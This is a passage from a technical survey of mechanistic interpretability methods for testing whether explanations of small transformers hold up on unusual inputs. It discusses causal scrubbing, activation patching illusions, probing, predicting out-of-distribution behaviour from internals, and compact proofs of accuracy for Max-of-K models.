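The increase from 88% to 93% reflects a real correction to the hypothesis. Strings such as ")(()" have equal numbers of both brackets but start with a closing one, and the count heads treat them as unbalanced. But a researcher could not have told from the 88% alone that the hypothesis needed correcting.

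The more detailed claims did worse, including the claim that a first-layer head computes the proportion of open brackets for the count heads. Replacing that head's output in these paths with its output on a random string lowered the recovered loss only from 88% to 84%, so the score gives only modest support to this claim.

These percentages also make the scrubbed model's performance look better than it is. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. Recovering 88% of the loss corresponds to a loss of about 0.52, barely better than that baseline, and recovering 72% corresponds to about 1.2, which is much worse. The scrubbed model still contains some information, since one version with a loss of 0.56 classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".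 Its loss was high partly because it was confident when it was wrong.

An average can also hide failure on a whole class of inputs. In the first test of how the depth head gets its information, the recovered loss was 77%, but almost all the lost performance was on balanced strings. The loss on those strings was 3.61, which is what a model would score if it always gave the right answer a probability of under 3%. The test was unusually demanding because it drew the depth head's input at each position from a different string, and a single sign of imbalance among up to 40 positions could change the answer.

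The problem is worse with rarer inputs. Suppose an explanation works perfectly except on 0.3% of inputs, where the scrubbed model has a loss of 10. The average loss is then about 0.03, so the explanation recovers 99.3% of the loss while failing completely on those inputs. For the bracket classifier, the researchers scrubbed only random strings and left out the adversarial strings, which were also in its training data and which the model struggled with.

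Scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always agree on the test data. The nesting rule and the counting rule gave the same answer on the strings used to train Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' bracket models, so scrubbing on such strings could not show which rule a part of the network computes. Redwood Research acknowledges this limit and another. A more specific hypothesis can score better for the wrong reason, because drawing several activations from different inputs may remove a signal that would have exposed an error. As a remedy, Redwood suggests letting an adversary add the details to a hypothesis that lower its score most.

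One of the method's authors later wrote that they did not really know what the recovered-loss figures meant, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. That seems the better standard for judging the robustness of an algorithmic model.

### Reading a value and using it

Probes are an easier way to look for a proposed algorithm's variables. The RASP-L conjecture leaves open whether models that generalise to longer inputs run anything like the short programs that solve their tasks. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* tested this by training probes to read the programs' intermediate values, and linear probes succeeded for several algorithms. Interventions showed that the subspaces the probes found were crucial for high accuracy.

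That makes it unlikely that the values were unused by-products. But a model may need a subspace for a purpose other than the one the program assigns it. To establish the purpose, one would change an intermediate value and check whether the answer changes as it would in the program.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient for the task. For transformers that generalised to longer inputs, this often produced a simple, readable program. The method does not require a researcher to guess the algorithm first, so it avoids one weakness of probing for a chosen list of values.

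A model can also contain exactly the values one expects and not use them in the expected way. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from zero at the right, is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The formula suggests first computing $B^D$, then dividing $N$ by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by $B$. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data.

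The probe results were consistent with these steps. At the token for $D$, a linear probe predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly and accounted for 96% of the variance in the rounded quotient, compared with 50% for a linear formula using only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$. But probes could also read much of this from networks with random, untrained weights, in some cases nearly as well. The architecture and the way numbers enter the network can therefore make a value readable before the network has learned anything.

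Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the $D$ token. They ran the model on one problem but replaced what the output positions read from that token with what those positions would have read in a second problem. If the output positions were reading the quotient, a different $N$ or $B$ in the second problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the second problem differed only in $D$, the model switched to that problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

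So the quotient can be read at the $D$ token, but the output positions take only the value of $D$ from that token. A search for a smaller circuit suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine there. The search found 18 connections across the three models, 17 of which occurred in all three.

This rules out only one route for the step-by-step calculation. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions, which may still compute a quotient. The small circuit scored only 93.4% on its own, about six points below the full models. That average does not show whether the extra errors were spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of problem.

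### Backup components

Backup heads can make an important head seem unimportant when a researcher ablates it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues studied this "Hydra effect" in language models and found that backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 4 to the logit difference, ablating it would then lower the difference by only 1.2, and with a perfect backup the difference would not change.

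A researcher can account for backups by restoring the head in a corrupted run, where the backup is corrupted too, or by ablating the head and its backup together. Testing every pair of heads takes only 66 ablations in a model with 12 heads, though backups may involve more than two parts. Another option is path patching, which changes only what one part sends to one other part. This can separate a head's direct effect on the output from the responses of later layers.

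Studying the backup itself also helps assess robustness. If the backup handles short carry chains but not long ones, ablating the main head on ordinary sums will make the backup look more reliable than it is.

### Activations the model would not normally produce

Some interventions put the network into a state that no input would produce. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In a test of factual recall with GPT-2 XL, the largest effect of patching MLPs was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, noise made one attention head appear to hurt performance, although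 earlier work had found that head helpful.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings and recommend replacing words instead. Replacements are easy to make in algorithmic tasks, where a program can generate any number of sums with the same format but a different carry.

Even natural inputs can produce an unnatural state if the researcher patches only part of an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when the part is a single direction or a small subspace. A network with one input $x$ and three hidden activations is enough to show it. Let the hidden activations be $h=(x,0,x)$ and the output be

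$$y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The network computes its output from $h_3$, since it never uses $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero on every input. We can patch a run on $x=1$, where $h=(1,0,1)$, along the direction $(1,1,0)$, using a run on $x=5$, where $h=(5,0,5)$. The two runs differ by $(4,0,4)$, whose component along that direction is $(2,2,0)$. Adding this component to the activations from $x=1$ gives $(3,2,1)$, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

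This is the output for $x=5$, so the direction seems to store $x$, even though the patch did not change $h_3$, the only activation that carries $x$ to the output in normal use. The patch used the difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Patching each activation separately reveals the problem, because patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ has no effect, while patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5. Comparing the patched activations with those from ordinary inputs would also reveal it, because $h_2$ is never 2 on ordinary inputs.

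Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated. The definition may well be too broad, but a direction that works only by activating a dormant path is poor evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs, let alone unfamiliar ones. Testing the direction on inputs that weren't used to find it guards against overfitting, but the example above would pass that test for every value of $x$, so it is also necessary to check which activations the patch changes.

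### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network, in which part of it is replaced with something simpler, such as a few main directions or a small set of typical attention patterns. Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this approach on transformers trained on bracket languages and code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on tests of generalization. Sometimes the simplified version failed to generalize when the original did, and sometimes it generalized better.

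An error of the second kind may be more dangerous for a tester, because the simplified description makes the model look more reliable than it is. The noise it leaves out may cause the model's errors on long inputs.

To test a proposed mechanism, researchers can compare the original and modified models' answers, including their wrong answers, on the inputs of interest. In modular addition, they can replace the neurons with fitted waves and check every possible input, which can show conclusively whether the replacement reproduces a given model's behavior. With brackets or long sums, they can check only a sample, so agreement on random strings is weak evidence of agreement on deeply nested ones.

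### Changing the weights

Adding noise to the weights tests how much error a computation can tolerate. In the earlier modular addition example with modulus 59, a single frequency gave the right answer a score only about 0.006 higher than the nearest wrong ones. If noise in the weights shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, each of the nearest wrong answers overtakes the right one about 48% of the time. With three frequencies the gap was 1.06, and noise of this size would almost never close it.

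Adding noise therefore tests the margin between answers, not whether the rule is correct. The invented adder that drops long carries could have large margins on every digit and keep making the same mistakes under heavy noise. Margins can also differ between inputs. In a network that uses the Pizza method, pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle get weaker scores, so noise should affect them first. An average over all pairs would overstate the network's tolerance for noise on those pairs.

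Pruning removes weights or neurons from a network. Kruthoff selected neurons in the final MLP that were more active on sums with carries than on sums without. In one two-layer model, removing about 86 of these neurons destroyed the model's ability to carry but left its performance on other sums intact. This supports the claim that carrying has its own set of neurons. Someone who pruned a model and tested it mostly on sums without carries could therefore remove the whole carrying mechanism without noticing.

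Further training differs from other perturbations because it can repair or replace a mechanism. Kruthoff's three-digit models did not handle longer sums, but adding a tiny number of them to the training data, or training on them afterwards, extended the method to six digits. Since so few examples were enough, most of the mechanism for adding and carrying was probably reusable, and the obstacle may have been how the models handled new positions. A new mechanism could also produce good accuracy after further training, so confirming that the extended model still works the same way would require repeating the ablations on six-digit sums.

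### Repeating the intervention on a stress set

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts used to obtain them. Ablation results appear to have the same limit, since in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' bracket models, an ablation's effect on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who wants to claim that a mechanism is robust should therefore repeat the intervention on the stress set.

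Suppose the invented adder is computing 5555 + 4444 = 9999, and a researcher patches in a units carry from another sum without changing the units digit. A correct carrying mechanism would pass the carry through the three nines and answer 10009, but the invented adder drops the carry and still answers 9999. The three columns after the units all add to nine in only one in a thousand random sums, so 1,000 random interventions would have a 37% chance of missing this case.

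The meaning of a failed intervention depends on whether the model answers correctly without it. If the model gets long carry chains right but patching the carry has no effect on them, it probably uses another mechanism or a backup for them. If the model gets them wrong, the researcher can locate where the carry disappears by patching it into each column in turn and finding the first column from which it reaches the answer.

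The results should also be reported separately for each chain length, because an average over the stress set can hide failures on the hardest cases. As with ordinary tests, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 interventions without a failure at each length.

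## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

An intervention shows how a model responds when a researcher alters its activations, but someone who uses the model usually wants to know how it will respond to new inputs. Researchers can test an interpretation directly on that question by inspecting the model only on familiar inputs, predicting what it will do on new ones, and then running it to check.

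A prediction based on a model's internals also has to be more accurate than simpler predictions. If 90% of the models from a training recipe fail on long inputs, anyone who knows a model came from that recipe can predict failure and be right 90% of the time without looking inside it.

### Training data that fit two rules

Li and colleagues designed their bracket classifiers for this kind of test. The training strings fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule, but the rules give different answers on "())(". The counting rule accepts this string because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule uses the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Here the depth is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the nesting rule rejects the string because the depth falls below zero at the third bracket.

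The training and validation data contained no such strings. Every string either satisfied both rules, like "(())", or broke both, like "()))".

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on 200,000 of these strings, going through the set five times. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (including none). They trained each combination 15 times, with different initial weights or data orders.

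The new test set had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Li and colleagues scored each model by the share of these strings it rejected, so a model that always follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that always follows the counting rule scores 0%.

### Counting, nesting and a leftover heuristic

Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers to the new strings and found three clusters. One followed the counting rule and included 66 models that scored exactly 0%, 61 with one layer and five with three. Another came close to the nesting rule, but few models followed it strictly. Only 28 models rejected at least 90% of the new strings, and only three rejected all of them. Changing just the initial weights or just the data order could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

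The 18 models in the third cluster scored about 55%, which is close to chance, but their almost identical answers show that they weren't guessing. They accepted strings that started with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, and about 55% of the new strings start with a closing bracket.

These models cannot be using the first-bracket rule on familiar strings. That rule would wrongly accept half of the strings that break both rules, giving a validation accuracy of about 75%. But every model reached at least 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training and stayed in the weights after the model learned a better method. On this account, the better method overrides the old circuit on familiar strings but not on new ones.

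Two observations support this. Only one-layer models trained without weight decay ended up with the first-bracket rule (18 of 30), while all 60 with weight decay learned to count. Weight decay tends to remove weights that the model no longer needs. Many of the one-layer counting models also seem to have applied the first-bracket rule to the new strings for part of training. But Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five saved points in each run, and they did not locate the circuit.

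If they are right, ablations that use only familiar inputs will miss some internal faults. When the model overrides a circuit on those inputs, removing the circuit can leave every answer unchanged, even though the circuit can still control the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### Attention heads that predict nesting

The bracket models classify the string at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues examined how much each head attends from this marker to each position in the string. They call a position a violation if its depth is below zero, like the third position in "())(".

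Let $a_j$ be the attention to position $j$ and $d_j$ the depth there. A head favours violations on a given string if some threshold $t$ separates them from all other positions:

$$a_j\ge t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad d_j<0.$$

The head favours non-violations if the condition holds with $d_j\ge 0$ instead. A head counts as hierarchical if it favours either violations or non-violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

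Almost all hierarchical heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching. Violation-detecting heads favour violations on every string, while sign-matching heads favour whichever kind of position the string ends on. For example, a sign-matching head favours violations on "()))", which ends at depth −2, and non-violations on "())(((", which ends at depth 2. On familiar strings, sign-matching heads were much more common than violation-detecting heads.

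A model that only counts brackets has no obvious need to mark where the depth falls below zero. Li and colleagues therefore expected models that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. A possible explanation, from Wen and colleagues' work on brackets, is that a transformer can track nesting even when its attention is spread evenly.

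Li and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting which rule a held-out model follows. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. In the first column, the held-out models were a random sample. In the second, they shared a combination of depth and weight decay that no other model had.

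| Information used | Random held-out models | Unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already seen models with the same settings could predict the rule better from those settings than from the attention patterns. The internals helped when the settings were new, where predictions were well above chance but far from certain. The second column is more informative because the first includes one-layer models. These are easy to rank because they never had hierarchical heads and never learned nesting.

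The general statistics, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though they don't take nesting into account. Attention patterns on familiar strings can therefore help predict behaviour on new ones, even if we don't understand how the model tracks brackets.

### Ablating the predictive heads

Li and colleagues used the ablation mentioned earlier, which evens out every head's attention, to test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. If the heads carry out the rule, the ablated model should accept more of the badly nested strings.

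Ablation made models reject fewer of the new strings if their heads detected violations on those strings, but more if their heads matched signs. Both types of head were associated with nesting, but the second type worked against it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had the same effects but smaller.

All the new strings end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends more to the positions that are not violations and may draw attention away from the brackets that reveal the faulty nesting. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conjecture that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The heads are unlikely to be vestigial, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay.

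Li and colleagues found the reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have seen, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. This is probably because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings detect violations on the new ones. The heads behind the prediction may therefore be more involved in carrying out the nesting rule than the reversal suggests.

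The same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on familiar strings, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues infer that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. To turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause, and both rules gave the same result on every training sentence.

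The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

This time the predictor was an attention head in one of the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question starts. The head had to put more than 20% of its attention there on at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. Among all the models that favoured the rule, 85% had such a head.

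These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured the main-clause rule. Finding the head in a model therefore raises the estimated probability that the model favours this rule from 67% to 76%, and not finding the head lowers it to about 40%. The head scored 0.76 on the ranking measure used for the bracket models.

The reason for the association is also less clear than with brackets. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show the same pattern. The attention pattern alone is therefore not evidence for one rule over the other, and the prediction depends on the correlation across the 79 models.

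Ablating these heads changed the models' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average and caused no errors on familiar sentences. Neither effect seen in the bracket models reappeared. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal as proof that such cases exist, but do not claim that it is general.

### Predicting individual errors

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this. It reports that the best features for predicting a model's errors on new inputs are the ones the model uses to produce its answers.

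Huang and colleagues worked mainly with one pretrained language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and five tasks. Two tasks had exact rules: saying whether a price lies between two bounds, and completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The other three were naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The researchers then changed parts of the prompts that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names.

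The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, builds on interchange interventions. They start with an algorithm for the task and a set of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. In the name task, the algorithm has a variable for whether the right name comes first or second in the prompt. To find a subspace of the activations that carries this variable, they look for directions along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the model's answer as the algorithm predicts.

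Suppose the model then receives a new prompt with two Chinese names and picks the second. The researchers copy the contents of the subspace from this run into a run on a familiar prompt that lists Mary and then John. If the model used its usual mechanism on the new prompt, it should now answer "John", the second name. They repeat this with several familiar prompts, and the more often the expected name appears, the more likely they judge the original answer to be right. The check can use the model's own answer to the new prompt, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one.

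Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other was a linear probe trained to separate right from wrong answers, using activations not chosen for their causal role. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers under one change from each task. It shows only the best variant of each baseline.

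| Task and change | Confidence | Non-causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Countries, all examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased request | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten such changes. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar prompts, and a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted errors in the price task better (0.96 against 0.91). The methods differed mainly on unfamiliar prompts. In the country task, confidence did as well as simulation when the examples in the prompt came from Vietnam and the model was right 89% of the time. When the examples came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score of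 the best confidence measure fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

This comparison changes both the method and the features. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the causal subspace. In the price task with a different currency, moving the probe from the last token to the causal subspace raised its score only from 0.63 to 0.69, while simulation reached 0.86, so most of the gain came from the method. The features made a larger difference with Chinese names, where the probe's score rose from 0.61 to 0.81. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable was at the last token anyway, and the probes scored almost the same.

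A feature can also strongly affect the answer and still be a poor predictor of whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues found such features in some early layers. They suggest that the model computes the values of these features easily, whether or not its final answer is right. If so, a fault later in the network would leave those values intact.

### Whether the two results conflict

The studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

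| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 270 small bracket classifiers and 79 models that form questions | Mainly one pretrained language model |
| Prediction | Which rule a model follows | Whether a particular answer is right |
| Evidence | Attention on familiar inputs | Activations on the new input, compared with a mechanism found on familiar ones |
| Main baselines | Training settings | Confidence and non-causal probes |

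Knowing whether a model has a hierarchical head can help distinguish it from other models, but cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because the head is either present for all of its inputs or absent for all of them. Across many models, having such a head can correlate with following a rule even if the head does not implement the rule, because the same training conditions may produce both the head and the rule-following behaviour.

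Huang and colleagues needed a feature that varies between inputs. If later layers don't use such a feature, its correlation with errors on familiar prompts may be coincidental and disappear on other prompts. It is therefore unsurprising that causal features did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments and that non-causal features were still informative in Li and colleagues'.

The disagreement is over how far the result extends. Huang and colleagues write that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads in the question models are evidence against this as a general claim, because they helped to predict the rule even though ablating them changed almost nothing. But a score of 0.76 is only moderately reliable, and backup heads could have hidden an effect of the ablation. Li and colleagues did not compare causal and non-causal features as predictors, so their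 experiments cannot show which kind predicts better.

The two methods would also be useful at different times. Li and colleagues' predictor needs no new inputs, so it is strictly a forecast. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt first, so it could alert a user to a doubtful answer but would not show a developer in advance which kinds of prompt might cause problems. *Inside-Out* uses the circuits of image-recognition transformers to develop measures for both purposes when the new data have no labels.

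### Finding failures by reading the weights

A smaller experiment used the weights of individual toy models to predict particular inputs on which they should fail. A researcher trained transformers with no MLPs and at most about 10,000 parameters on sequences of 24 letters. Each sequence consisted of a random block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, written four times. After the first block, a model can predict every letter by copying.

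The researcher examined the path that leads straight from a letter's input vector to the output scores, bypassing the attention heads. For a path that maps letters to letters, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its matrix indicate whether a letter raises or lowers its own score. A convenient summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|},$$

which is near 1 if the path promotes copying the current letter and near −1 if it suppresses it. In all three models the value was close to −1. This makes sense as a habit, because two neighbouring letters in a random block are the same only one time in 26. But it implies that the models should do badly on blocks such as AABBCC, in which letters come in pairs.

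For a one-layer model with a modification that helps it copy, the average loss rose from 1.24 on random sequences to 2.31 on sequences with doubled letters. For a two-layer model, it rose from 1.40 to 2.31.

These sequences belong to the training distribution, because every block of six letters was equally likely. A random block consists of three doubled pairs with probability (1/26)³, or about 1 in 17,600. Training used 2.56 million sequences, so only about 150 would have this form, and a random test set of a thousand sequences would probably contain none.

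The researcher also predicted how the same two models would differ on sequences unlike any in training, which start with twelve different letters, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. From the attention patterns, the two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest point from which it could copy, and the one-layer model for a recent one. The two-layer model should therefore continue with XYZRST and the one-layer model with ABCDEF. The losses agreed with both predictions:

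| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRST, repeated | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEF, repeated | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model's preference is overwhelming, while the one-layer model's is slight. The two models' losses were much closer on random sequences.

The experiment's results come from one model of each kind, so another seed might suppress repeated letters less. The attention heads also suppressed recent letters, and the researcher did not remove the direct path to see whether performance on doubled letters recovered, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Someone listing unusual blocks might have thought of doubled letters without looking at the weights. Still, the analysis identified a specific class of failures, and a program could then generate any number of examples.

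### What such predictions require

Correlating attention patterns with rules requires training many models. Li and colleagues' bracket models needed only about 25 hours on a single modern GPU, but nobody could train hundreds of copies of a large language model for this purpose. A correlation found in one population of models may also fail in another. The hierarchical heads became less informative in models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, and a new architecture or dataset would be a bigger change.

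Both main studies also relied on knowing what to look for. Huang and colleagues had an algorithm for each task, although a partial one was sometimes enough. The exam questions ranged from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they shared was selecting one of the listed options. Simulation did only slightly better than confidence on these questions (0.81 against 0.77).

Li and colleagues designed the bracket models' data with two rules in mind. They discovered the first-bracket rule by looking at the models' answers to the new strings, and the absence of hierarchical heads would not have revealed it. This kind of predictor can show that a model probably does not follow the nesting rule, but not which of the many other possible rules it follows instead.

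Once the candidate rules are known, there is usually a quicker test than examining the model's attention. Running a bracket model on a few strings such as ")(" and "())(" shows which rule it follows. Prediction from internals would be most useful when nobody knows which inputs distinguish the candidates. The letter-copying experiment is the better guide for that case, because it used the weights to choose the inputs and the model's answers to check them.

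In large models, tools for reading activations may add nothing to what a reader can infer from the text. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* reports that AI agents with such tools predicted the effects of edited prompts on a language model no better than agents that only read the transcript.

Researchers who predict a model's behaviour from a simplified version of it must also account for the mismatches described earlier. Friedman and colleagues simplified two-layer bracket models by keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that determine the second layer's attention. This left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the simplified model often disagreed with the full model, which remained almost perfect. Anyone using the simplified model to forecast the full model's behaviour would therefore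 have predicted many failures that did not occur.

A different simplification, in which each position in that layer attends only to its highest-scoring token, erred in the other direction. It matched the full model well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the full model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified one did slightly better.

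## Proofs and certificates

If a model adds a million random pairs of numbers without an error, we know its answers to those million sums and can estimate how often it errs on others. A guarantee covers every member of a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers usually get one by reasoning from the trained weights, and its value depends on exactly what they prove. The guarantees developed so far cover three different things:

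- The model's accuracy: the model answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly.
- A circuit's agreement with the model: for every input in some region, the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's output.
- The stability of a circuit search: the search would still select the same components after a few changes to the examples it starts from.

Only a guarantee about accuracy concerns whether the answers are right.

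### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove that a model is accurate is to run it on every possible input. This brute-force proof works for modular addition, which has a few thousand input pairs, but not for ten-digit addition, which has 10²⁰. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether understanding a model's mechanism could shorten such a proof.

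Gross and colleagues used the Max-of-K task, in which the model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments K was 4, the greatest length at which brute force was feasible. The numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. They trained 151 transformers with different seeds, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models got 99.92% of all sequences right.

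Each proof combines a general theorem with the result of a calculation on a particular model's weights. The theorem shows that the calculation never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy, so the result is a lower bound. The researchers use their interpretation of the model to choose the calculation, but the theorem holds even if the interpretation is wrong, so a mistake there can make the bound uselessly low, such as 0%, but can't make it false.

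The head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Even if the sequence contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 53% of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so each number raises its own logit.

Copying was less reliable for the smallest numbers. In a typical model, only numbers of about 7 or more were guaranteed to raise their own logit the most. About one in 7,000 random sequences contains only numbers from 0 to 6, so this is another possible weakness that an ordinary test set would barely cover.

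### One proof, step by step

Consider the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20. The model should answer 50, and to prove that it does, we have to show that 50 gets a higher logit than every other number. Take one of these wrong answers, such as 31. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the $i$-th number in the sequence, and let $c_i$ be the amount by which copying that number favours 50 over 31. The last number also affects the output directly through the residual stream. Because attention weights sum to one, we can include this effect by adding it to every $c_i$. The model then prefers 50 to 31 exactly when

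$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}c_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}>0.$$

The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator matters. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the numerator for 50, 12, 31, 20 is the average of the numerators for 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20, so it is positive if both of those are. The same holds for every other wrong answer, so we know without running the model on the mixed sequence that it gets that sequence right if it gets the two simpler ones right.

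The models almost ignore the order of the numbers. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. A proof must still account for the small effect of order, so for each combination of numbers the calculation uses the order that is worst for the model.

It is then enough to check each combination of a largest number, a last number and one other number, with different numbers of copies. There are about 87,000 such combinations, compared with 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues also computed the effect of each part of the network once and reused it. Altogether, the number of arithmetic operations fell from about 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, a factor of about four million. They call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

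On average, the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Most of the gap to 99.92% arises because the proof counts a mixed sequence as unproven whenever one of the simpler sequences fails in any order, even if the model answers the mixed sequence correctly.

A random test of a few thousand sequences would estimate average accuracy more closely than the proven bound does. However, the proof provides certainty rather than statistical confidence, and it identifies sequences that the model must get right. But the guaranteed accuracy is an average, so a valid proof that the invented adder is at least 99% accurate would not reveal that it drops long carries. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other input distributions, so one could instead try to prove a bound for a stress set.

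### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

A cubic proof is short for a vocabulary of 64 tokens but not for a language model's vocabulary of 50,000, whose cube is about 10¹⁴. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to bound parts of the model separately, which can discard information.

Suppose the margin of the right answer is $f+g$, where both terms depend on a number $y$. If $y=1$, then $f$ is 0 and $g$ is about 10. If $y=2$, then $f$ is 10 and $g$ is about 0. In both cases, another number can shift $g$ by up to 1 in either direction. The margin is never below 9, but minimising $f$ and $g$ separately and adding the results gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because this combines the $f$ for $y=1$ with the $g$ for $y=2$. We can avoid this by first adding the average of $g$ for each $y$ to $f$. The minimum of this new sum is 10 and the rest of $g$ is never below −1, so the bound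 is 9.

Variations on such tricks gave 100 proof strategies shorter than the cubic one, for a total of 102 including the cubic proof and brute force. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
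| Shorter than cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The last proof saves nothing over the third at this size, but some of its steps would grow more slowly in a larger model.

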